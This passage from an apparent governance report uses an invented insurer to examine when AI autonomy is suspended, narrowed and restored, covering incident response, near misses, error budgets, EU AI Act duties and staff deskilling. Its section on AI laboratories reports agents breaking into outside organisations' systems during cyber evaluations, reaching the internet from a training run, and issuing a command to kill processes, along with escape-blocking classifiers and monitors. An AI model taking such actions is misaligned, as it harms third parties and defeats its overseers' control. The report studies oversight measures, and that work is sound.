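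The FDA's approach is the most useful for the insurer because it fixes the test before anyone knows the result. The insurer could write a plan that lets the claims team adopt a newer version from the same vendor if it passes an 8,000-claim comparison with a margin of 0.5 points. A new vendor or tool would fall outside the plan and need a decision from the head of claims. The weakness is that the FDA's plans depend on the maker controlling the changes. The insurer can specify which tests a new version must pass, but it can't describe in advance what the vendor will change.

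### When there is no time to test

If the insurer's AI had run on Fable 5, the insurer would have lost the model on a Friday and worked without it for the next 12 working days. Anthropic's other models were still available, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to consider, before switching, whether their validation procedures, data restrictions and promises to customers needed further review.

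The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The same reasoning applies to generative AI, even though the Federal Reserve's guidance excludes it. An untested substitute should start with less autonomy than the model it replaces, however well it scores on public benchmarks.

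Requiring approval for every claim would leave the insurer's six reviewers with a backlog of 8,400 claims after 12 days. A more practical fallback might let the substitute settle each day's 550 low-risk claims in group D, with payments held for a day while reviewers check 50 of the claims at random. Reviewers would use their remaining capacity to approve 250 of the 450 riskier claims. The other 200 would wait or go to staff outside the review team. If they all waited, the backlog after 12 days would be 2,400.

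If the substitute erred on 5% of group D claims, reviewers doing the random checks would have an 83% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. One error could be bad luck, but two or three would justify stopping payments for the whole group. This emergency permission should expire after, say, ten working days unless the substitute has passed a replay.

The insurer can avoid most of this by testing a substitute before it needs one. Replaying 500 claims through a backup model every quarter would cost about $250 at $0.50 a claim, and staff would need time to audit the disagreements. A backup from the same vendor is usually easier to connect, but one from a different vendor also protects the insurer if the first vendor has an outage or the two have a dispute.

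Returning to the original model is another change. Fable 5 came back under the same name, but with a stricter classifier and another model answering some of its requests. The insurer should replay its test claims before restoring the old autonomy level, and keep the substitute available until it has the results.

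## Incidents: stopping, narrowing and restoring autonomy

Most of the triggers so far wait for enough cases to rule out chance. A serious incident leaves no time for that, because the same fault may be about to cause harm again. Suppose the invented insurer lets its AI email claimants about injury claims, and one morning a claimant phones to say she has received a stranger's medical report. Nobody knows yet whether the fault lies in the model, the address list or something a member of staff did. The insurer should act before it can explain what happened, in this order:

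1. Stop or contain the activity.
2. Preserve the records.
3. Find the permission that made the harm possible.
4. Reduce autonomy for every action that uses that permission.
5. Set the conditions for restoring it.

### From the first alarm to a narrower permission

The best stop is the narrowest one that certainly covers the fault. Here that means stopping every message the AI sends about injury claims. There are about 150 of these a day, and staff can send them by hand for a while. The AI can go on settling windscreen claims. If the insurer can't tell how far the fault extends, it should stop all outgoing messages and narrow the stop as it learns more. Any claims handler should be able to stop the AI, but only the head of claims should be able to restart it.

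If the AI sends 150 messages over an eight-hour day, a stop that takes two and a half hours lets another 47 go out. OpenAI's staff took that long to end a training run by hand after an alert on 20 September 2026, when the automatic shutdown failed, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a much shorter limit for its most urgent alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The insurer should test its own stop every few months and count how many messages still go out.

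Someone should then save the records, including the model version, the prompt, the permissions, the documents the AI read and any approvals, before anyone edits the prompt or restarts the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and cut off researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Securing a model without deleting it contains the danger and lets investigators examine it later. The insurer can't do this with a vendor's model, so it has to rely on its own logs and ask the vendor to keep theirs.

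Finding the permission that allowed the harm is usually quicker than finding out why the model erred. The insurer can ask which permission, if removed, would have made the harm impossible. Here, the AI could write to any claimant on file, although it only needed to write about the claim it had open. The restriction should cover emails, letters and messages through the website. If the insurer blocked only email attachments, the AI could still paste a diagnosis into the body of an email.

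The insurer should also search old messages for the same mistake, because the people affected may not know about it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

After a rare failure, a period without incidents is a poor condition for restoring autonomy. Suppose the AI misdirects one message in 30,000, or about one every 200 working days. Even if the insurer fixes nothing, it has a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes in the next four weeks. It would learn more by changing the software so that a record can go only to the claimant it belongs to, then testing the change with 300 records deliberately addressed to the wrong claimant. If the software blocks all 300, the insurer can be 95% confident that the software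 misses fewer than 1% of mismatches like those. The insurer should make passing this test the written condition for restoring autonomy in the first week, before the extra work makes staff impatient to have the AI back.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or a later check. If the insurer responds only to actual harm, it will react more strongly to a $400 overpayment than to a misaddressed medical report that bounced because the recipient's mailbox was full.

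| Event | Actual harm | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI overpays a windscreen claim | $400 | $400 | Correct it and count it in the error rate |
| A misaddressed medical report bounces | None | A disclosure nobody can undo | Respond as if it had arrived |
| Software blocks a misaddressed report | None | The same, if the check had failed | Count it, and investigate if the count rises |
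| A clerk happens to notice a $50,000 payment on a $500 claim | None | $49,500 | Require approval for large payments |

The bounced email deserves the full response because nothing the insurer designed prevented the harm. The blocked email is less urgent because a control worked, but counting such cases gives an early warning. Suppose the software catches 95% of misaddressed records, so that one gets through for every 19 it blocks. At two blocked messages a month, the insurer should expect a leak every nine or ten months on average. At eight a month, it should expect one every two or three months, and the rise in blocked messages lets it act before the first leak. A trigger set at five or more blocked messages in a month would be reached by chance in about one month in 20 at the old rate, and in nine months out of ten at the new one.

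Amazon takes a similar view of small incidents. In a statement about a minor outage, discussed below, it says it reviews incidents "irrespective of customer impact" to deal with problems before their potential impact grows. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A workable limit is to count an error as a near miss only if it would have caused harm had one control failed or one piece of luck gone the other way. Without such a limit, almost any error could be imagined as a near disaster. If every report of a near miss leads to weeks of manual approval, or to blame, staff will stop reporting them. A short, narrow restriction on the system is usually enough until someone has examined the case.

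### The outages at Amazon

In the best-known dispute over AI and outages, press reports and Amazon's own account differ on what happened and what changed afterwards.

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Its earlier article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, cites employees who said AI tools got the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

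Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. By its account, the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but in both, someone had more access than they should have. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Peer review addresses that excess access whether the engineer or the agent made the bad decision. It also reduces the agent's autonomy for one class of action without taking the tool away.

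In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. The company blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an engineering meeting on 10 March, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

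In a separate statement, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements were false. It told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for such changes.

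| Outage | Financial Times | Amazon | Did it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS cost service, December 2025 | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Misconfigured access, not AI | Yes, but its share of the blame is disputed |
| Second AWS incident | Linked to an AI coding assistant | Denies that a second event affected AWS | Unclear |
| Retail outages, March 2026 | Internal note cites AI-assisted changes among the factors | One involved an AI tool's advice | Yes, in one case |

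Neither account identifies the six-hour outage as the one that involved AI. Amazon has a commercial interest in defending Kiro, but its statement is specific, and a note written before a review may contain guesses that the review corrects. The public evidence supports the claim that AI was involved in one AWS outage and one retail outage, but not the wider claim that AI-written code had been breaking Amazon's online store.

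The sign-off rule is also a poor fit for the March incident as Amazon describes it. The AI only gave advice, so it already had the lowest level of autonomy, and a rule about AI-assisted code changes might not have applied. Correcting the wiki and limiting how much damage one engineer's mistake can do would both have helped. Amazon accepts that its systems let the error spread further than they should have.

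Senior sign-off is an obvious response, and other companies will consider it whether or not Amazon adopted it. The main objection is that it gives more work to senior staff, who are already the scarcest. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026. Some of its engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

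Suppose a software team has 40 junior and mid-level engineers who each submit five AI-assisted changes a week. If a careful review takes half an hour, ten senior engineers each spend 10 hours a week on sign-off. If three of them leave, the other seven each spend about 14 hours. If AI then doubles the number of changes, they each spend nearly 29 hours, and they'll probably start approving changes with little checking, as overloaded reviewers do. Requiring sign-off only for the tenth of changes that could affect many customers would reduce this to less than three hours each. The senior engineers would no longer catch small mistakes in the other changes, but they could give the riskiest ones enough attention to catch large mistakes.

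### How AI laboratories stopped and resumed work

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work in 2026 after models acted outside their limits. Most of these pauses affected internal research, so customers could still use their models, unlike during the suspension of Fable 5. Much of that research used reinforcement learning (RL), a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

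| What stopped | For how long | What allowed it to resume | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model | Not stated | New tests, and monitoring of whole sequences of actions | Limited access restored by July |
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Resumed by 18 August, then halted again in September |
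| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Fixes, blocked internet access and attacks on its own defences | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Several weeks, according to Reuters | Safety practices for outside testers | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | A classifier that stops escape attempts | Mostly resumed, with some still paused on 31 August |

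OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest case of an organisation using failures to set the conditions for restoring access to a model. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

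OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. How minor this near miss was depends on what else was running there. OpenAI gives no counts, and the replay covered only known failures, so the test could justify only limited access. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

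OpenAI responded more broadly to the Hugging Face incident. By its account, it paused all research workloads in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them to resume one at a time. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra, its most capable model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

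These measures didn't prevent the next incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it should not have been able to do. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, these could resume only after staff had verified that they had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking it themselves. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

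The second condition mattered because checking only the original gap would have left other flaws in place. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, resumed training on 1 October, and later described the new controls in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

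The main weakness is that OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its conditions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in its internal systems in an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the groups said on 22 October that they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

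Anthropic resumed the paused work in stages. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal cyber evaluations stopped only briefly and resumed with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. External evaluations resumed once the company had set practices for its partners, such as verifying that a test environment is isolated before each evaluation and stating in every prompt what the model may do. Reuters reports that external evaluations were paused for several weeks, but Anthropic's post uses "several weeks" only for the pause in RL environments. At the end of August, some of those environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier.

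An earlier freeze at Anthropic shows how a flawed item can return to use. In April, the company stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and required every repaired one to pass a new review. The review flagged problems in more than 10% of them. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. At the insurer, the manager who wants the AI's email permission back shouldn't decide whether a warning was false.

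Passing the old tests is also weak evidence after an incident, because the system had presumably passed them before. Anthropic admits in a later assessment that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. A one-page version would suit the insurer, recording the permission that changed, the test that would have caught the incident, the result and the person who accepted it.

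### Error budgets

An incident doesn't always justify taking autonomy away. Engineers who run large online services accept that some failures will happen and decide in advance how many they will tolerate. Site reliability engineering, a discipline that began at Google, calls this allowance an error budget:

error budget = (1 − reliability target) × period

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows a budget of 43.2 minutes of failure. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Agreeing on this rule in advance spares developers and operators an argument after every outage. At this target, a six-hour outage like Amazon's would use up more than eight months of budget.

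The insurer could set a monthly budget for decisions it has to correct after a complaint. Once corrections reached that number, it would give the AI no new claim types, tools or permissions until the next month. If half of its 8.8 escaped errors a day lead to complaints, it can expect 88 corrections in 20 working days, so it might set the budget at 100. If errors doubled, corrections would reach 100 by the twelfth day. Even if the error rate stayed the same, they would reach 100 by chance in about one month in nine, which is tolerable because the AI's existing work continues. Complaints arrive late, so this budget should supplement the weekly audits.

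The analogy fails for rare, severe harm. Suppose the AI sends a medical file to a stranger once in every 500,000 claims, or about once in two years. In 24 months out of 25, it will make no such mistake and the budget will look untouched, though the risk remains. Unspent budget can even encourage managers to take more risk, as it is meant to in software. Unlike an outage, a disclosure also doesn't end when the service is restored. And a budget would count a wrongly refused payment for urgent treatment the same as a late windscreen payment.

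For severe harm, the allowance should therefore be zero, and one incident or serious near miss should be enough to activate the trigger. A zero allowance means that no such incident counts as normal, even if the insurer expects some to happen.

### Duties to suspend and report under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of these responses compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

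A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss doesn't meet this definition, but the deployer may still have to suspend use, because that duty depends on possible harm.

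Article 73 makes the provider report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused it, or probably did. The latest date depends on the harm:

| Incident | Report due after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

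The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer. Article 26(5) sets no condition for resuming use, so the deployer has to write its own.

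Like the oversight duties in Article 14, Article 26(5) applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it should take practical effect on the same dates. The insurer's claims system will probably fall outside both articles, for the reasons given earlier. But the GDPR already applies, and if the insurer is subject to it, the insurer must notify the data protection authority of the misdirected medical report within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

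## Loss of human skill: when people can no longer check or replace the AI

Manual approval, the fallback for many of the triggers discussed so far, works only if staff still know how to decide a claim. The insurer's reviewers now mostly read the AI's drafts and rarely decide a claim from scratch. If they lose that skill but keep approving decisions they can no longer judge, the AI effectively gains autonomy even though nobody has changed a setting.

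Suppose the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 50% over two years. They would catch 8 errors a day in groups A and B instead of 11.2, and the errors that escape would rise from 8.8 to 12 a day, costing an extra $1,280 a day. An audit of the AI's decisions would not detect this decline, because the AI would be no worse than before.

Skill can disappear in three ways, and each needs its own test and response.

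| Loss | Example at the insurer | How to detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established skill fades | A reviewer can no longer value an injury without a draft | Test on old claims with the AI off | Regular unaided claims |
| Newcomers never acquire the skill | A recruit has only ever edited the AI's drafts | The same test, before they may approve anything | Training claims without the AI |
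| Staff stop understanding the AI's work | Nobody can explain why storm payments have fallen | Ask the people responsible to explain | No new permissions for that work until someone can |

### Harder cases and less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when computers were taking over the control of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be awkward. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But failures often happen in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than before, despite having had less practice.

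Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automatic system learned the work by hand, but their successors will not have. A company can therefore run well for years on skills that its newer staff don't learn. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

Her argument fits the insurer closely, because the AI settles the 550 easy claims in group D, which recruits would once have learned on, and people see only the riskier ones. It fits less well in one respect, which is that claims handlers have more time than plant operators. An operator may have minutes to act, while a handler can look up the policy or ask a colleague, so a handler who is out of practice will probably still manage the work, but slowly.

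### What happens to experienced people

Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Deciding a claim consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. The study tested the pilots at only one period in their careers, so it doesn't show how far each had declined.

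The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

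The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. A heavier workload is harder to rule out. The clinics did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and doctors in a hurry may find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not fall.

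A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
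| When the later ones took place | While doctors used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% |

The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss disappears once doctors work without the tool for a while. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest growths, which doctors may be the first to miss. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss either. The experienced doctors' detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

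Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. So the evidence that experts lose skill to AI is limited, but the Norwegian result gives the insurer little reassurance. Its reviewers use the AI every day, and the Polish doctors also used it regularly, on about half their cases. The insurer needs to know how well its reviewers would do on their first day without the AI.

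### Newcomers who never learn

The evidence about learning is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

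The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The paper reports the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

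Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that the quiz came minutes after the task and may not predict long-term skill. The company sells AI coding tools, so this result runs against its commercial interest.

Some earlier results point the other way. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator did as well as others once it was taken away, and no worse a week later. Their training also included changing code by hand, which may be why they learned. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 GitHub users when Italy cut off access to ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without it, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. But ChatGPT was only a few months old when Italy cut it off, so nobody could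 have lost years of practice by using it.

Newcomers may also learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 junior developers, most of whom said that learning through AI was shallower than reading and trial and error. Twelve said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI had already told them. At the insurer, a recruit who stops asking why a claim is suspicious would learn less, and the senior handler would have fewer chances to notice what the recruit doesn't know.

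### Work that nobody understands

People can keep their general skill and still lose track of what the AI has built for them. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they lose track of what their code should do more often when they work with AI, though they find and fix bugs about as much as before.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of the same problem in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, merged changes with traceable AI use received 64% fewer reviewer comments per 1,000 lines than changes in early 2024, and other changes received 54% fewer. The share of those other changes reviewed by another person stayed at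 about 80%.

Fewer comments per line may not mean fewer comments in total. Regular contributors' code output nearly tripled over the same period, so reviewers could be giving the same attention to much more code. Comments are also only a sign of attention, and Bodkin and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the code. They acknowledge that a drop in comments doesn't prove that understanding has fallen.

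They propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. Those people can use software to find and display the work, but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what was done and why.

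If team members can't show that they understand the work, the organisation pauses the release of anything that depends on it until they can. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has released. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

An invented case in the paper shows what ordinary checks can miss. A team's software ranks AI training runs and promotes the best one automatically. Colleagues have reviewed every change to the code, and the team lead explains the design well. The lead says the ranking leaves out runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, the code shows that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs' scores, so an unfinished run could win.

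Nobody has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the AI company's, and its results would not bind the company. They concede that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understood everything or that the audit was too weak to detect what they didn't. The pilot could still show whether separate auditors give the same grade, which needs to be established before any release depends on the method.

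The insurer could start smaller by having an auditor pick a claim twice a month that a reviewer approved that week and ask the reviewer to explain the decision with the AI's reasoning hidden. A year of these checks would cover 24 claims, which is enough to reveal a widespread problem but not an occasional one.

### Measuring the skill reserve

The insurer's skill reserve is the amount and quality of work its staff could still do without the AI. It depends on how many people are qualified, how quickly they can take over, and how well they decide claims unaided.

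If each of the six reviewers can decide 25 claims a day and they stop all other reviewing, they can cover 150 claims, or 15% of the daily volume. The real figure may be much lower. Suppose two of them joined after the AI arrived and have never decided a claim alone, and the other four are out of practice and manage only 15 claims each on the first day. Together they would then cover 60 claims, or 6%. An insurer that counted only its staff would not find this shortfall until a vendor outage.

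To measure quality, the insurer could have each reviewer decide 20 difficult old claims every quarter without the AI, using claims for which an audit has already established the correct decision. The 120 claims would take about five days of one person's time. Suppose the team got 85% of such claims right when the tests began. If its skill hasn't changed, it has about a 5% chance of getting 95 or fewer right in any quarter. If its skill has dropped to 75%, that chance is 88%.

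Twenty claims are too few to judge one person's skill reliably. A reviewer whose true rate is still 85% will get 15 or fewer right about one time in six, so in most quarters at least one of the six reviewers would seem to have lost skill by chance alone. The insurer should use the team's total as its trigger and retest any reviewer who scores low.

The insurer must remove access to AI during the test, not just tell people to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning.

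Everyday work done with AI can't replace tests of what people can do without it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests where nobody enforces a ban on AI. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in skill if one lets AI replace practice and the other uses it to practise better, and that testing them without AI helps to tell them apart. The evidence is indirect, because Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as fewer attempts per problem.

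The insurer already measures how many planted errors its reviewers catch. That number can fall because the reviewers have lost skill or because they are tired. If it stays low after the insurer cuts their workload, lost skill is the more likely cause.

If the team scores 95 or lower, the insurer should give some claims back to people, which lowers intensity. Requiring more approvals would be the wrong response, because the approvers are the people whose skill has faded. The insurer could return to the old arrangement once the team gets at least 100 right. A team that is back at 85% accuracy has about a 74% chance of reaching that score, compared with 2% for a team still at 75%.

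### Keeping the reserve up

**Scheduled unaided work** is the most direct response. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At the insurer, deciding a claim takes as long as two reviews, but a group A or B claim no longer needs a review if a person decides it. If the six reviewers decided 20 of those claims a day between them, their daily workload would rise from 250 reviews to the equivalent of 270, or 90% of capacity. Each would get about 17 unaided claims a week, and the AI would handle 2% less of the total. None of these studies establishes how much practice is enough, so the insurer would have to adjust the number using the quarterly scores.

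Short spells of manual work also seem to make people better monitors. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do several tasks at once in a flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. An automatic system watched the engines, and the participants had to notice when it failed. At first they missed many failures. Halfway through the second session, some participants took over the engine task for 10 minutes, then handed it back. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. Detection improved whether everyone in a group took over or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

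The experiment measured attention over an hour and a half, not skill over several years. It supports spreading claims handled without the AI through the working day instead of saving them for one day a month.

**Drills** measure how quickly people can take over. If the insurer turns the AI off for half a day, six people can decide about 75 claims. If they choose the riskiest, about 50 claims that need review are left over, which the reviewers' spare capacity can cover in one day. The AI can process the other claims as soon as it is back on. A drill can expose problems that a test on old claims would miss, such as a reviewer who no longer has a login for the pricing database. The reviewers should get no warning, but the head of claims needs to know so that no urgent payment waits.

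**Recording a person's judgement first** makes the reviewer decide rather than just agree with the AI. The reviewer writes down a decision and the main reason for it before seeing the AI's. This takes about as long as unaided work, so the insurer can do it for only some claims. Every disagreement reveals a mistake by the reviewer or the AI. Budzyń and colleagues say future studies should examine techniques that force people to think for themselves, so we should not yet assume that this one protects skill.

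**Protected training tasks** let newcomers practice without the AI. A recruit might decide 300 claims alone, with a senior handler explaining each mistake, before getting permission to approve any. At 10 claims a day, this takes six weeks. If the quiz results hold for claims work, the recruit could still safely ask the AI what a policy term means, but not how to decide a claim.

**Lowering intensity** is the most expensive response and the hardest to reverse. Giving all 50 daily injury claims back to staff would occupy two people full time. If those claims are all in groups A and B, the six reviewers would be at 100% of capacity, and the insurer would need a seventh to bring that down to 86%. Lowering intensity makes sense when the skill is rare, a mistake is serious, and drills have shown that too few people could take over.

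### When a skill can safely be let go

Maintaining every skill would be wasteful. People have given up many skills to machines without regret, and practising one of them takes time away from other things. The UK's Science Media Centre published expert reactions to the Polish study, which include this view in the words “who cares if more cancer is identified”.

The trial figures give it some support. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and having used it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, then detection improves overall as long as AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. This calculation combines figures from different patients and clinics. It may also overstate AI's benefit, because some doctors in the trials' unaided groups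 may already have lost skill through using AI, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues raise.

The same expert reactions include the reply that a biased AI could make its mistakes “at a massive scale if left unsupervised”. An organisation can therefore let its staff lose a skill only if nobody needs that skill to check the AI and the organisation has a tested substitute for when the AI is unavailable.

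Adding up invoices by hand meets both conditions, because ordinary software can do the sum and check the AI's answer. Valuing an injury meets neither, and pricing windscreen claims is in between. The insurer could test a second model as a substitute, but it still needs an auditor who knows what a repair should cost. Otherwise it won't find out if both models rely on the same outdated price list. It could let most handlers lose that skill and pay two or three auditors to keep it, as long as those auditors regularly price claims themselves and are not all close to retirement.

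## What to do when several triggers point in different directions

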